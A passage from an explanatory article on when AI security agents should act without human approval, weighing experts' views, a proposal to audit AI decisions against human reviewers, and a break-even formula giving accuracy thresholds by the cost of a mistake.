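Some of these speakers have a commercial interest in the answer. Google Cloud sells security products, so it may gain if customers decide that people are too slow. But Checkmarx also sells security software, and Yalon took the opposite view. Smith, Khalfan and Boda are responsible for defending their own companies, which would be harmed by either a missed attack or a wrong response. Khalfan and Boda disagree less than it first appears. Khalfan removed people only from selected cases, and Boda objected to letting an agent lead the whole defence, so both could accept an agent that isolates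 laptops by itself but asks before touching a payment system.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggested a way to settle the matter with data. A company would log every decision its AI makes and have a person say whether they would have decided the same. As agreement approached 100%, the company would become confident enough to remove the person. As in an audit of closed emails, the reviewer should answer before seeing the AI's decision. Even a fair score treats all disagreements alike, whether they concern a laptop or a factory. The break-even rule instead gives a separate requirement for each action:

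$$p > \frac{qC - w}{dt + qC}$$

With the earlier figures, if a mistake costs \$5,000, an agent should act alone when it is right more than 35% of the time. That threshold rises to 95.5% if a mistake costs \$200,000 and to 99.5% if it costs \$2 million.
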